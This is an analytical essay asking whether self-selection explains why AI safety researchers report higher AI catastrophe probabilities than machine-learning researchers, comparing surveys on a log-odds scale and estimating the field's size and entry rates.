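# Can selection alone explain why AI safety researchers give higher catastrophe estimates than machine-learning researchers?

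## What would it mean for selection to explain the gap?

People who work on artificial intelligence disagree about whether it could cause a catastrophe, and much of the disagreement is between machine-learning researchers and AI safety researchers. Machine-learning researchers build and study systems that learn from data, the technology behind today's chatbots and AI agents. AI safety researchers, a much smaller group, try to prevent AI from causing a catastrophe. Some look for ways to make advanced systems do what people intend, and others test models for dangerous abilities or work on policy. When surveys ask both groups how likely a catastrophe is, safety researchers typically give higher estimates.

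A catastrophe estimate is a person's stated probability that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human control. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, provides the best-known figure for machine-learning researchers. It surveyed 2,778 authors from six leading publication venues in October 2023. The respondents' median probability of an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction, was 5%. A recent figure for safety researchers comes from the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only meeting of leading people in the field. Fifty-nine attendees gave a median of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100.

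The two surveys worded their questions differently, and the 5% figure is three years old. Opinion among machine-learning researchers may have changed since then. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems. Still, 5% and 25% are fair headline numbers, and the difference between them is the gap that needs explaining.

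One explanation is self-selection. People choose jobs partly because of what they already believe, and somebody who puts the risk at one in a million has little reason to spend a career on reducing it. Suppose 100 people each guess the risk. Twenty say 1%, twenty say 2%, twenty-five say 5%, twenty say 10% and ten say 20%. The remaining five say 30%, 30%, 40%, 50% and 50%. Those five take jobs reducing the risk, and the other 95 take other jobs. A pollster who later surveys both groups finds a median of 40% among the five and 5% among the rest. That gap existed before anyone took a job, and nobody had to change their mind, learn anything or exaggerate to produce it.

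### Measuring the gap

The gap is better measured in odds than in percentage points. Going from 5% to 25% and going from 50% to 70% are both moves of 20 points, but the first is a much bigger change of mind. Odds compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it does not. The machine-learning researchers' 5% is odds of 1 to 19 and the safety researchers' 25% is odds of 1 to 3, so the safety researchers' odds are 19/3, or about 6.3, times as high. Moving from 50% to 70% multiplies the odds by only about 2.3.

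Taking the natural logarithm of the odds turns multiplication into addition and gives a scale called log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)):

| Probability | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 to 19 | −2.94 |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | −2.20 |
| 25% | 1 to 3 | −1.10 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 |

On this scale the gap is −1.10 − (−2.94), or about 1.85 once the rounding is undone.

The main reason to prefer log-odds is that a given piece of evidence should move everyone by the same distance on that scale. If a finding is three times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that is not, then under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, everyone who sees it should multiply their odds of catastrophe by three. Somebody at 5% goes to about 14%, and somebody at 25% goes to 50%. The second person moves almost three times as far in percentage points, but both move by 1.10 in log-odds. The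 log-odds scale also has no floor or ceiling, which makes it easier to describe a population's opinions with a bell curve.

Log-odds stretch out differences between very small probabilities. The step from 0.1% to 1% (2.3 units) counts for more than the entire gap between the two professions, even though a sceptic's choice between those two answers on a survey may not reflect much thought. Log-odds are also undefined for an answer of exactly 0%.

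The choice between mean and median matters too. In the example above, the pool (everyone who could have become a safety researcher, whether or not they did) had a median of 5% but a mean of nearly 8%, and five people's estimates made up about a quarter of the total. Catastrophe estimates are generally skewed this way, because most are near zero and can't go much lower, while a few reach 50% or more and raise the mean. Grace and colleagues found a mean of 9% and a median of 5%. At the summit the mean was 34% and the median 25%.

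So it is easy to exaggerate the gap by comparing one group's mean with the other's median. The safety researchers' mean is 34% and the machine-learning researchers' median is 5%, a gap of 2.28 in log-odds. The gap is 1.85 between the two medians and 1.65 between the two means. The median has another advantage here, because the person in the middle stays in the middle when percentages are converted to log-odds, while an average taken before the conversion generally differs from one taken after it.

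### Three claims in one sentence

"Selection explains the gap" can mean at least three things, and people slide between them:

(a) Selection could produce a gap of this size.

(b) Selection did produce it.

(c) The safety researchers' higher estimates are therefore mistaken.

Claim (a) is about arithmetic, and it requires a pool with enough spread of opinion, a small enough share of people entering the field, and a strong enough link between belief and career. The example of the 100 guessers shows that some set of numbers meets these conditions, but the real numbers may be quite different. In fact, the example overshoots, since its five recruits average 40%.

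Even if the real numbers do fit, (b) does not follow. Suppose instead that, among the same 100 people, a lottery gives the five jobs to people who all guessed 5%. They spend two years reading the arguments and working with AI systems, and by the end their estimates average 40%. The pollster again finds five safety workers averaging 40% and a median of 5% among everyone else. Selection on belief played no part this time, but the pollster could not tell this case from the first with a single survey. They would need to know what the five believed before they started.

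Claim (b) also comes in degrees. Suppose people who enter safety work typically start with an estimate of 15% and rise to 25% after some years, while everyone else stays at 5%. Selection then accounts for half the gap in percentage points but about two thirds of it in log-odds, and experience accounts for the rest. Anyone who says selection explains "most" of the gap therefore needs to name the scale.

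The step from (b) to (c) is the one people most often take without noticing. Suppose the 100 people live below an old dam and each estimates the chance that it will fail within ten years. Five of them have read the engineers' inspection report, which describes serious cracks. Their estimates are high, so they volunteer for the repair crew. Selection explains the whole difference between the crew and the rest of the town, and the crew's estimates are the best in town. Now suppose instead that there is no report and the five are just nervous. In that case, the crew's estimates are the most likely to be too high. A survey would produce the same results in both cases, but they differ in how much of the original disagreement came from information and how much from error.

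There is some evidence that AI experts who know more about safety ideas are also more concerned. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the prediction that advanced AI systems with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with ideas of this kind. One would expect this pattern if people enter safety work because they know something others do not, but also if people who are already worried read more about what worries them. The finding therefore makes the inspection-report story a real possibility but does little to show whether it is true.

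Claim (c) can also be true when (b) is false. In the lottery story, the five recruits' 40% could be wrong because they read one-sided material and talked only to one another, which has nothing to do with who got the jobs.

### Who has made the argument

An early version of the selection argument was about when human-level AI would arrive, not how dangerous it would be, and it applied to AI researchers in general. *Selection bias from optimistic experts*, a page by AI Impacts, the research group that later ran the survey of machine-learning authors, argued that people who expect fast progress in AI are more likely to go into the field, which would make their forecasts of human-level AI too early. In a collection of public predictions, the median researcher working specifically on human-level AI expected it about two decades sooner than the median AI researcher outside that subfield.

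AI Impacts conceded that expertise was hard to rule out as the cause of the difference, so it treated the two decades as an upper limit on the selection bias. It reasoned that wishful thinking and several other causes would also make insiders' forecasts earlier, while few obvious causes would make them later. The limit is only as reliable as the claim that few causes would make forecasts later. If working in a field tends to moderate people's views, selection must have produced a larger gap than the visible one, which experience then narrowed. The same caveat applies to catastrophe estimates.

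According to the page, most of the bias should be in the small group, because removing a few people from a large group hardly changes its average. This holds for the 100 guessers. When the five leave, the average of the other 95 is 6.2%, only 1.7 percentage points below the original 7.9%, while the average of the five is 32 points above it.

Selection also affects whose opinions get recorded. AI Impacts (2015) imagined ten people writing books about the year 2050, each expecting AI in a different decade of the century. Only those who expect it before 2050 mention it, so a reader collecting predictions finds only the early ones. Catastrophe estimates that people volunteer in essays and interviews are probably biased upward by a similar process, since people who think the risk is negligible seldom publish a number. A survey that approaches every author at a conference has less of this bias.

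The argument came up again when the organisers of the 2026 summit published their results and warned that the respondents were self-selected and probably leaned towards people who already thought the risks deserved attention. One commenter agreed that a group defined as "AI safety leaders" selects for high concern, and added that people who think advanced AI is far off have less reason to become safety leaders. The same commenter said that people worried about AI's present-day harms often call themselves AI ethicists and would be unlikely to attend such a summit. This is a modest version of claim (b), because it implies only that the summit's average is high compared with that of experts in general, not that either average is closer to the truth.

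Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, applied the idea of selection to arguments rather than people. In an essay on very high estimates, such as 80% by 2070, Sempere observed that a small, intelligent community has spent years producing arguments that AI is dangerous, while no community has put the same effort into finding arguments against. The essay quotes members of Samotsvety, Sempere's forecasting group, comparing the situation to Christian apologetics. Full-time apologists far outnumber full-time anti-apologists, so a fair-minded person who enters the debate will find that one side has a polished answer to everything. Likewise, a neuroscientist or engineer who hears the case for AI risk and finds it absurd will usually "bounce off" and go back to work. Their objections stay weak because nobody spends years improving them.

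None of this makes the view wrong, as is conceded in the quoted discussion. Defenders of evolution were right, and they also built up large libraries of rebuttals to creationists. Sempere did not reject the risk either, and put the chance of doom at around 10%.

The economist Philip Trammell has described how such a filter could work, in a passage that Noosphere89 (2025), in *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?*, quotes at length. How compelling an argument seems to a listener is its true strength plus a random error. People who find the first round of arguments weak stop listening, and only the rest hear the second round. For example, if a case has five steps, and each independently persuades 80% of the people who hear it, then of 1,000 people who start, 328 accept all five steps and 672 drop out. Of those who reach the last step, 80% become believers. Whichever step a given sceptic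 rejected, 80% of the people who heard it accepted it. Whether or not the conclusion is true, the believers can truthfully report that most people who engage deeply end up agreeing with them, and that each sceptic rejected a step most listeners accept.

This differs from the story of the 100 guessers in a way that matters for claim (c). Suppose somebody is picked at random and paid to study the subject. If only people are filtered, that person would find both sides fairly represented. If the arguments are filtered too, they would find a well-developed case for alarm and a thin one against it, and might end up with a high estimate even though they were picked at random.

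Not everyone thinks the filter is this strong. In a reply to the post, Raemon described reading critics' responses for about four years and concluding that many had not understood or addressed the main points. Raemon took this as evidence for the arguments. Noosphere89 agreed that bad criticism is some evidence for a view, but held that the filter is so hard to remove that arguments alone can provide only limited evidence.

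## How large is the gap between the two groups?

The gap of 1.85 comes from comparing one survey of machine-learning researchers with one survey of safety researchers. Comparing other surveys of the two groups gives gaps from zero to almost 3. The size of the gap that selection has to explain therefore depends on which surveys one trusts, and that depends on who answered them and exactly what they were asked.

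### The machine-learning surveys

AI Impacts polled authors from two large machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, in 2016 and again in 2022, when 738 people replied (17% of those contacted). In 2023 Grace and colleagues added three more conferences and a journal. They found working email addresses for 18,459 people who had published in any of the six venues the year before, and 2,778 (15%) replied.

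Nearly all of them answered a question about AI's overall impact. They had to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" (machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers) will exist at some point, and then divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

Each person also got one of three more direct questions, picked at random, about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The general version was about future AI advances causing this. The loss-of-control version was about it happening because humans cannot control advanced AI systems. The 100-year version was the general one with a time limit.

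| Question in 2023 | Answers | Median | Mean | Share at 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall impact: extremely bad outcome | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| General version | 1,321 | 5% | 16% | 47% |
| Loss-of-control version | 661 | 10% | 19% | 51% |
| 100-year version | 655 | 5% | 14% | 41% |

The median estimate was 5% for extinction from AI advances in general but 10% for extinction from loss of control of AI. These answers are inconsistent, because loss of control is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction. Different people answered the two versions of the question, so chance may explain some of the difference, but its size has more to do with people's preference for round numbers. On the general version, 47% of respondents said 10% or more, compared with 51% on the loss-of-control version. That difference of four percentage points was enough to move the median from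 5% to 10%, a change of 0.75 in log-odds, which is 40% of the headline gap.

The median of 5% for overall impact is more reliable, since 58% of respondents gave at least 5% and only 38% gave 10% or more. The mean for this question is much lower than for the others, probably because people who have to divide 100% among five outcomes are reluctant to put most of it on one.

The median estimate on the overall-impact question was also 5% in 2016 and 2022, but the share of respondents who gave an extremely bad outcome at least an even chance rose from 3% to 9% between those years, according to AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023). The mean estimate fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023, even though ChatGPT came out between the two surveys.

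Grace and colleagues cite a 2019 survey that found a median below 5%. Zhang and colleagues put a similar question to NeurIPS and ICML authors, and the 524 who took part gave a median answer of 2%.

### Who replied

In the 2023 survey, 85% of the people contacted did not respond. If researchers who worry about AI were more likely to respond, the true median is below 5%.

Grace and colleagues tried to prevent non-response bias by paying respondents $50 for about 16 minutes' work and by describing the topic only as "the future of AI progress". They looked up public information on 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People working in industry were 61% as common among the respondents as among the non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. The shortage of industry researchers probably matters little, because they and academics both had a median of 5% on the extinction questions. People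 in Asia were somewhat less likely to reply, and respondents who had studied there had a median of 10%, so their underrepresentation would make the overall figure too low.

Only 10% of respondents said they had given "a great deal" of thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace adds that those who had thought about the subject little or very little also had a median of 5%. So a small group of worried respondents who had thought a lot about the subject did not produce the overall median. The views of the 85% who did not respond are still unknown.

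Among respondents, 58% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. If fewer than about 49% of non-respondents would have done the same, the median for everyone contacted would be below 5%. A difference of nine percentage points between people who answer surveys and people who don't is quite possible.

In 2024 AI Impacts invited non-respondents to explain why they hadn't taken part, and two of the twelve who answered said they wanted to prevent harm they expected from such research. AI Impacts thought such objections might account for about 10% of non-respondents at most. If all of those objectors would have answered below 5% and the remaining non-respondents resembled the respondents, 52% of non-respondents would have said 5% or more, and the median would not move. If two in twelve non-respondents were objectors, the share would be 48% and the median would fall just below 5%. Correcting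 any such error would widen the gap, for example from 1.85 to 2.38 if the machine-learning median were 3%.

### Objections to the questions

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take the survey. He argued in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of the questions came from the point of view of people who already expect doom. Some required respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist, which not every AI researcher accepts.

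The complaint is fair for the overall-impact question, which assumes that such machines will exist, but the assumption makes little difference to the gap. Someone who gives an 80% chance that the machines will ever exist, and a 5% chance of catastrophe if they do, has an unconditional estimate of about 4%, only 0.23 lower in log-odds. The three extinction questions did not include the assumption, and their medians were 5% or higher.

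Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, later regretted taking part in the survey because its questions invited speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, noted that the six venues did not include the main AI ethics conferences, and suspected that busy senior people ignore such invitations, leaving a sample of juniors. The survey data support this suspicion only in part. Authors with more than 1,000 citations were less likely to reply, but 59% of those who did gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, about the same share as among everyone else. Among people with 20 or more years in their field, the figure was 48%, so a sample with more veterans might have had a slightly lower median.

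Dietterich objected more broadly to asking for such numbers at all, since most respondents do not analyse the risk carefully and nobody asks them to justify their answers. Grace agrees that the forecasts are rough and that nobody should act on the exact figures. The defence in the AI Impacts FAQ is that even poor guesses are enough to refute the old claim that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction. Governments also have to decide whether to speed up or restrain AI, and either decision depends on somebody's guess.

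In explaining the gap, the accuracy of the estimates matters less than whether people held them before the survey, because an estimate made up on the spot cannot have guided anyone's choice of career. Some also suspect that people who answer 5% really mean something like one in a million. Grace replies that anyone who believed that would enter 0% or 1%, and that it would be odd for the 5% answers to be confused while the many answers of 10% and 50% were sincere.

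A survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, led by University College London, used open questions, so researchers could raise their own worries instead of estimating the probability of one described to them. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, writes that the team questioned more than 4,000 researchers, and answers the title's question with "our survey suggests not". AI Impacts has criticised the survey for its 4% response rate and for leaving out a fifth of the completed questionnaires.

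The two surveys' results are more compatible than their headlines suggest. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5% may well think that AI-generated misinformation is certain, and will mention misinformation first when asked an open question. In the 2023 survey, 86% of respondents said the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. Answers to open questions may also reflect what drives people's careers better than prompted estimates do, because someone who says 5% when prompted but otherwise never thinks about extinction is unlikely to change jobs over it.

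### Evidence since 2023

AI Impacts ran its survey again in 2024 but does not seem to have published the results. The newer survey that Sandle reported in November 2026 suggests that the profession is worried, but it is hard to convert into a catastrophe estimate, because a researcher could favour slowing work on the most advanced systems whether they put the chance of catastrophe at 2% or 40%.

The most useful recent numbers are in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which reports a poll of AI experts, skilled forecasters and members of the public taken between 19 May and 10 June 2026. Participants estimated the chance that AI directly causes a catastrophe killing more than 10% of the world's population within five years. For the period up to 2100, the median expert estimate was 2% if AI progress before 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. An expert who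 gave both answers and thought the two scenarios equally likely would have an overall estimate of 6%, close to the 2023 median. However, the two surveys asked about different outcomes. The 2026 question includes disasters that humanity would survive, such as one that killed an eighth of the population, and excludes a permanent loss of human control in which no one died.

The panel's two answers differ by 1.69 in log-odds, nearly as much as the two professions' estimates do. So a machine-learning researcher and a safety researcher could agree about how dangerous slow and rapid progress would be and still give very different catastrophe estimates, because one expects slow progress and the other expects rapid progress.

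### The safety surveys

AI safety researchers are harder to sample than machine-learning researchers, who can be found through conference author lists. No similar list exists for AI safety, so each survey has reached people through employers or personal invitations.

In August 2020 Carlier, Clarke and Schuett wrote to 135 researchers at about a dozen safety and governance organisations, along with some independent researchers. Seventy-five (56%) replied. The survey asked how likely an "existential catastrophe due to AI" was. The term covered extinction and any permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, including through people misusing AI or humanity surviving but never using AI well. The median estimate was 10% and the mean was 23%.

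Nine months later a second survey produced much higher numbers. For *"Existential risk from AI" survey results*, Bensinger (2021) sent two questions to about 117 people, and 44 (38%) replied. Bensinger worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety group, and wrote directly to its research team and to people who had recently left OpenAI. Contacts at OpenAI, DeepMind, the funder Open Philanthropy and two university research centres passed the survey on to colleagues who worked on long-term AI topics.

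Both questions were about the chance that the future turns out to be worth "drastically less than it could have been". The median estimate was 20% (mean about 30%) for this happening because of too little technical safety research, and 30% (mean about 40%) for it happening because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended.

Carlier, Clarke and Schuett counted misuse as well as accidents, so their question covered more ways for things to go wrong. It is puzzling, then, that their survey gave the lower estimate, 10% compared with 30% in the other survey. The two surveys went to several of the same organisations, yet their estimates differ by 1.35 in log-odds, nearly three quarters of the gap between the professions.

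MIRI staff account for part of the difference. Their median answer to Bensinger's question about unintended behaviour was 70%, and they made up 5 of the 27 respondents who named an employer, compared with 1 of 43 in the earlier survey. But Bensinger's median is still 26% after excluding both MIRI staff and respondents who named no employer.

The answer format may also have affected the estimates. Carlier, Clarke and Schuett offered a menu that began at 0.0001% and had fourteen options below 10% but only two above 90%, which could have made low answers seem normal. Bensinger let people enter any number, but warned that knowing he considered the risk high might have swayed some of them. Nobody has measured how much any of these factors contributed to the gap.

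The most recent figures come from the 2026 Summit on Existential Security. Its organisers surveyed attendees in February 2026, before the event, and published the answers of the 59 who agreed to share them. The published estimates ranged from 5% to 95%, and the middle half lay between 14% and 50%. The lowest estimate, 5%, was the same as the median among machine-learning authors.

Attendees also expected AI to develop faster. Their median date for a 50% chance of AI that can do more than 90% of jobs was 2033, whereas the authors surveyed in 2023 gave 2047 for machines that can do every task. The second milestone is more demanding, so the two dates are not strictly comparable. Attendees who expected AI sooner tended to give higher catastrophe estimates, but the correlation was weak (−0.25), so their disagreement about speed explains little of the variation in their estimates.

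A critic of the summit survey objected that the organisers chose guests largely because the guests shared one cluster of ideas. According to the critic, the organisers then gave them memos by prominent members of that cluster, polled them, and presented the result as the opinion of the field's leaders. The critic guessed that the guests represented about 30% of thinking on the subject.

The organiser who replied agreed that an event about existential risk attracts people who take it seriously, but thought the critic overstated the memos' influence. Attendees' votes soon determined which memos got attention, and many people had probably answered the survey before reading any. The complaint about memos also applies more to the survey's questions about spending priorities than to the 25% figure, because the memos at issue argued for more work on people using AI to seize power.

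The complaint about the guest list is more serious, though the direction of the bias is unclear. Commenters said any such list should include groups such as MIRI, campaigners for a pause in AI development, and academic machine-learning researchers. More people from MIRI would probably raise the median, and more academics would probably lower it. Leaders may also be unrepresentative of their profession. A model of who enters AI safety predicts the estimates of everyone who works in it, including junior engineers who aren't invited to summits. If leaders are more worried than the people who work for them, the attendees' estimates exaggerate the gap.

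### What the pairings give

| Machine-learning median | Safety median | Ratio of odds | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (Zhang and colleagues, 2019) | 25% (summit, 2026) | 16.3 | 2.79 |
| 5% (general version, 2023) | 30% (Bensinger, unintended behaviour) | 8.1 | 2.10 |
| 5% (general version, 2023) | 25% (summit, 2026) | 6.3 | 1.85 |
| 10% (loss-of-control version, 2023) | 25% (summit, 2026) | 3.0 | 1.10 |
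| 5% (general version, 2023) | 10% (Carlier, Clarke and Schuett) | 2.1 | 0.75 |
| 10% (loss-of-control version, 2023) | 10% (Carlier, Clarke and Schuett) | 1.0 | 0 |

A sceptic could cite the bottom row to argue that there is no gap to explain. That comparison favours the sceptic, because it pairs the highest machine-learning median with the lowest safety median, from surveys three years apart. But round numbers alone don't explain why the medians are close, since the means in those surveys, 19% and 23%, are close too.

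The pairing with Bensinger's 30% has the opposite fault. A future can be drastically less valuable than it could have been without being a catastrophe in the ordinary sense. One of Bensinger's respondents pointed out that such a future could still be far better than the present. Machine-learning researchers never answered Bensinger's question, and some might have given a high probability too.

Ideally, both groups would answer the same question at the same time. A forecasting tournament in 2022 came close. Its participants estimated the probability that AI would drive humanity extinct by 2100, and Grace and colleagues report the medians:

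- 3% for AI experts
- 4.75% for general experts on existential risk
- 0.38% for superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events

In the tournament, the gap between the two kinds of expert is only 0.48, about a quarter of the headline figure. But there were just 15 general existential-risk experts, and the 95% confidence interval for their median runs from 1.9% to 14%. Not all of them were AI safety researchers, and the tournament's AI experts were not a sample of conference authors. The question also left out permanent disempowerment, which may be where the professions disagree most. One summit attendee put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment. The tournament is therefore good evidence that wording and sampling can greatly shrink the gap, but weak evidence about its true size. The superforecasters were 2.09 below the AI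 experts, a much larger gap than the one between the two kinds of expert.

The analysis below uses 5% against 25% as its working case. Of the available pairings, this one has the closest match in wording, since both questions are about extinction or permanent disempowerment. The time horizons are also close, because the 100-year version of the 2023 question also had a median of 5% and the summit's deadline was 2100. The pairing is also a fairly demanding test, because a model that can produce a log-odds gap of 1.85 can usually produce a smaller one with less extreme assumptions.

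Several differences probably make this figure too large. The summit's question did not mention AI, so the 25% includes risks from every source, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics. If attendees attributed two thirds of the danger to AI, as the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert did for mass-death catastrophes under rapid progress, their estimate for AI alone would be about 17% and the gap would be 1.33. Attendees probably attributed more than that to AI, so the correction should be smaller. The summit's "permanent human disempowerment" is also broader than the machine-learning survey's "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and some attendees said they counted futures that might not be bad.

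The machine-learning answers are also older, from October 2023 rather than February 2026 like the summit's, and views may have changed in those 28 months. If machine-learning authors would now say 10%, the gap would be 1.10 rather than 1.85. The main reason to think 1.85 might be too small is non-response in the 2023 survey. If the true machine-learning median were 3% or 4%, the gap would be 0.2 to 0.5 larger. On balance, 1.85 is more likely to be too high than too low, and a gap between 1.1 and 1.9 would fit the evidence reasonably well.

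## What share of possible recruits enters AI safety?

Whether selection could produce a gap of 1.1 to 1.9 depends partly on the entry rate, q, which is the share of the pool that becomes safety researchers. Suppose a field always hires the ten most worried candidates. With 100 candidates, it hires the most worried tenth, but with 10,000 it hires the most worried thousandth, whose estimates will be much more extreme.

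The share q is the number of people who work in AI safety divided by the number who could have. The first number is uncertain by a factor of two or three. The second depends on who counts as a possible recruit, and reasonable definitions give values of q from below 0.1% to about 10%.

### Counting the field

The most detailed count is *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, which estimates that the field had about 600 full-time-equivalent workers in technical AI safety and 500 in non-technical work such as policy, governance and advocacy. It lists 70 technical organisations and 49 non-technical ones, with a rough estimate of each one's size based on staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work. At the large AI companies, it includes only teams that work full-time on safety or on interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. It leaves out people who work on safety only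 part of the time, such as a researcher who spends half the week on safety methods and half testing how well models perform.

Several readers thought the total was too low. One said that Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, not the 30 counted. Another noticed that the new version had raised the figures for past years, and suggested that if later updates did the same, the true number of technical researchers would be 50% to 100% higher than the count. That inference is weak because the new version also switched to a method that treats every organisation as having always been its present size. This method counts 30 safety staff at DeepMind in 2010, the year the company started.

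The same assumption inflates the early figures. The analysis originally put the field at about 50 people in 2015. A commenter who remembered that period guessed at most 30 people were then researching catastrophic risks from AI, and the analyst agreed that 50 was too high.

| Year | Technical | Non-technical | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | – | – | 30 or fewer |
| 2022 | 300 | 100 | 400 |
| 2025 | 600 | 500 | 1,100 |
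| 2026 (projected) | 730 | 650 | 1,400 |

The 2026 row uses the analysis's growth rates of 21% a year for technical work and about 30% for non-technical work. Those rates may be too low, because the analysis may overstate the field's early size, which would make growth look slower. Growing from 30 researchers to 600 technical staff in ten years would require growth of 35% a year.

Other counts differ widely, mostly because they define the field differently. *Safety Research & Resources*, a wiki page, quotes an estimate by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that "several thousand people" work on major AI risks, including researchers in universities and the big AI companies. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, made a rough estimate from the staffing of AI companies and wrote that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight,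 which would mean a few hundred. For 2026, 1,400 is a reasonable working figure, but 2,800 would not be surprising.

### Three pools

The easiest pool to count is authors at leading AI venues. Grace and colleagues collected about 21,800 names from papers published in 2022 at the six venues they surveyed. Dividing the 1,100 safety workers of 2025 by 21,800 gives an entry rate of 5%. Using the 400 safety workers of 2022, which better matches the date of the papers, gives 1.8%.

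Both figures are probably too high, because many safety workers were never in this pool. Policy staff seldom publish at machine-learning conferences, and counting only the 600 technical workers of 2025 would reduce the 5% figure to 2.8%. The author list also covers only 2022, so it leaves out researchers who didn't publish that year.

AI Impacts reasoned that nearly everyone who works on catastrophic AI risk would be among the 10% of survey respondents who had thought "a great deal" about smarter-than-human machines. Some of that 10% must work on other things, and safety researchers were probably keener than most to take the survey. The entry rate among these authors is therefore very likely below 10%.

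This share may have fallen since then, because the pool of possible recruits may have grown even faster than AI safety. A commenter on the field-growth analysis cited an estimate that the number of machine-learning papers doubles about every two years. If the number of authors has grown as fast, the six venues would have about 87,000 authors in 2026, and 1,400 safety workers would be 1.6% of that.

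A second possible pool is everyone who builds AI systems, whether or not they publish. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, estimated that the United States had about 519,000 AI development workers in March 2026. This covers people who design, train, fine-tune, scale and deploy AI systems, but not those who just use AI tools in other jobs. The 1,400 safety workers equal 0.27% of that number. This overstates the entry rate, because the 1,400 work all over the world and the 519,000 are only in the United States. If the United States has a third of the world's AI developers, the entry rate is 0.09%.

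But most of these developers were never realistic recruits. Some have no aptitude for research, and many don't know the arguments for AI risk, so they have never had to decide whether to act on them. A third pool is the people who have the aptitude and have encountered the arguments. Nobody has counted them, and "encountered" can mean anything from seeing a headline to reading several books.

In one survey, 21% of AI experts had heard of instrumental convergence. If the same share of American AI developers knew the arguments reasonably well, the pool would be about 109,000 people and the entry rate would be about 1.3%. Developers are probably less familiar with such ideas than the surveyed experts, which would make the pool smaller, but including developers in other countries would make it larger.

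A narrower pool would include only people who have tried to enter the field. Between 2,000 and 2,500 people are expected to complete training fellowships, the usual way into safety research, in 2026. Many of these programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants. If they accept 5% on average and each applicant tries three programmes, there would be about 15,000 applicants. Adding the 1,400 people already in the field gives a pool of 16,400 and an entry rate of 8.5%.

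| Pool | Size | Safety workers | Entry rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fellowship applicants and current safety workers | 16,400 | 1,400 | 8.5% |
| Authors at six venues in 2022, with the 2025 safety count | 21,800 | 1,100 | 5.0% |
| The same authors, with the 2022 safety count | 21,800 | 400 | 1.8% |
| US AI developers who know the arguments | 109,000 | 1,400 | 1.3% |
| All US AI developers | 519,000 | 1,400 | 0.27% |
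| AI developers worldwide, if the US has a third | 1,557,000 | 1,400 | 0.09% |

The choice of pool affects how powerful selection looks. A very large pool makes the entry rate tiny, which makes it easy for selection to produce a large gap. Including a million engineers who would never have considered the work, or whom no safety organisation would have hired, therefore makes selection look more powerful than it is. Counting only fellowship applicants makes it look less powerful than it is, because most applicants are presumably worried already and much of the selection has happened before they apply.

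### Where recruits come from

The 500 non-technical workers show that machine learning is far from the only source of recruits. Governance organisations look for people who know how governments work, and some public-sector jobs require a law or policy degree, or a particular citizenship. Philosophers such as Nick Bostrom wrote much of the early case for AI risk, and MIRI's early research drew heavily on mathematics and logic. There does not seem to be a good census of what safety researchers did before they joined, so the share from each discipline is hard to estimate.

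Student groups are another route into AI safety. Most organisers of university AI safety groups study computer science or a related subject, and many hope to become researchers. Some people in support and recruitment roles previously ran groups for effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most useful ways of doing good and has long prioritised AI risk.

An established machine-learning researcher who becomes worried about AI and moves into safety work has changed professions. A student who becomes worried at 19, studies machine learning because of it and goes straight into safety work was never a machine-learning researcher in the ordinary sense. Both are selected for their beliefs, but the student is selected before they could appear in a survey of conference authors. Those authors are therefore an imperfect stand-in for the pool that safety researchers came from.

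The entry rate depends heavily on which group it is measured in. According to the wiki page *Field Building Analysis*, 37% of the people who took a 2022 course run by the training organisation BlueDot now work full-time in AI safety. MATS, a prestigious research fellowship, reports that 80% of those who took part before 2025 went on to work in the field. Rates this high would be useless in a model of selection from the whole pool, since people who sign up for such programmes have already taken most of the steps towards entering the field.

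### Employers and funders also choose

Many people who want to work in AI safety don't get in. Generalist job openings often attract hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom meet the employer's requirements. There are too few senior researchers to supervise newcomers, so employers look for people who can work without much help. A few dozen people worldwide decide on AI safety grants, and they cannot keep up with the demand for funding.

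The fellowships alone could supply more people than the field seems able to absorb. If half of the 2,000 to 2,500 people completing them in 2026 wanted to stay, they would need at least 1,000 jobs. At recent growth rates, the field adds about 300 jobs a year, plus any vacancies left by people who leave. Either many of the fellows will not find work in AI safety, or the field is much larger than the counts suggest.

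The entry rate depends on the number of jobs as well as the number of people who want them, and the two can affect the gap differently. If the most worried 1,000 people in a pool of 10,000 apply for safety jobs and 100 are hired, the entry rate is 1%. If employers choose only on skill, and skill is unrelated to worry, the recruits will have about the same range of estimates as the applicants, so the gap will be about the same as if the most worried 10% of the pool had entered. The gap will match a 1% entry rate only if employers hire the 100 most worried applicants.

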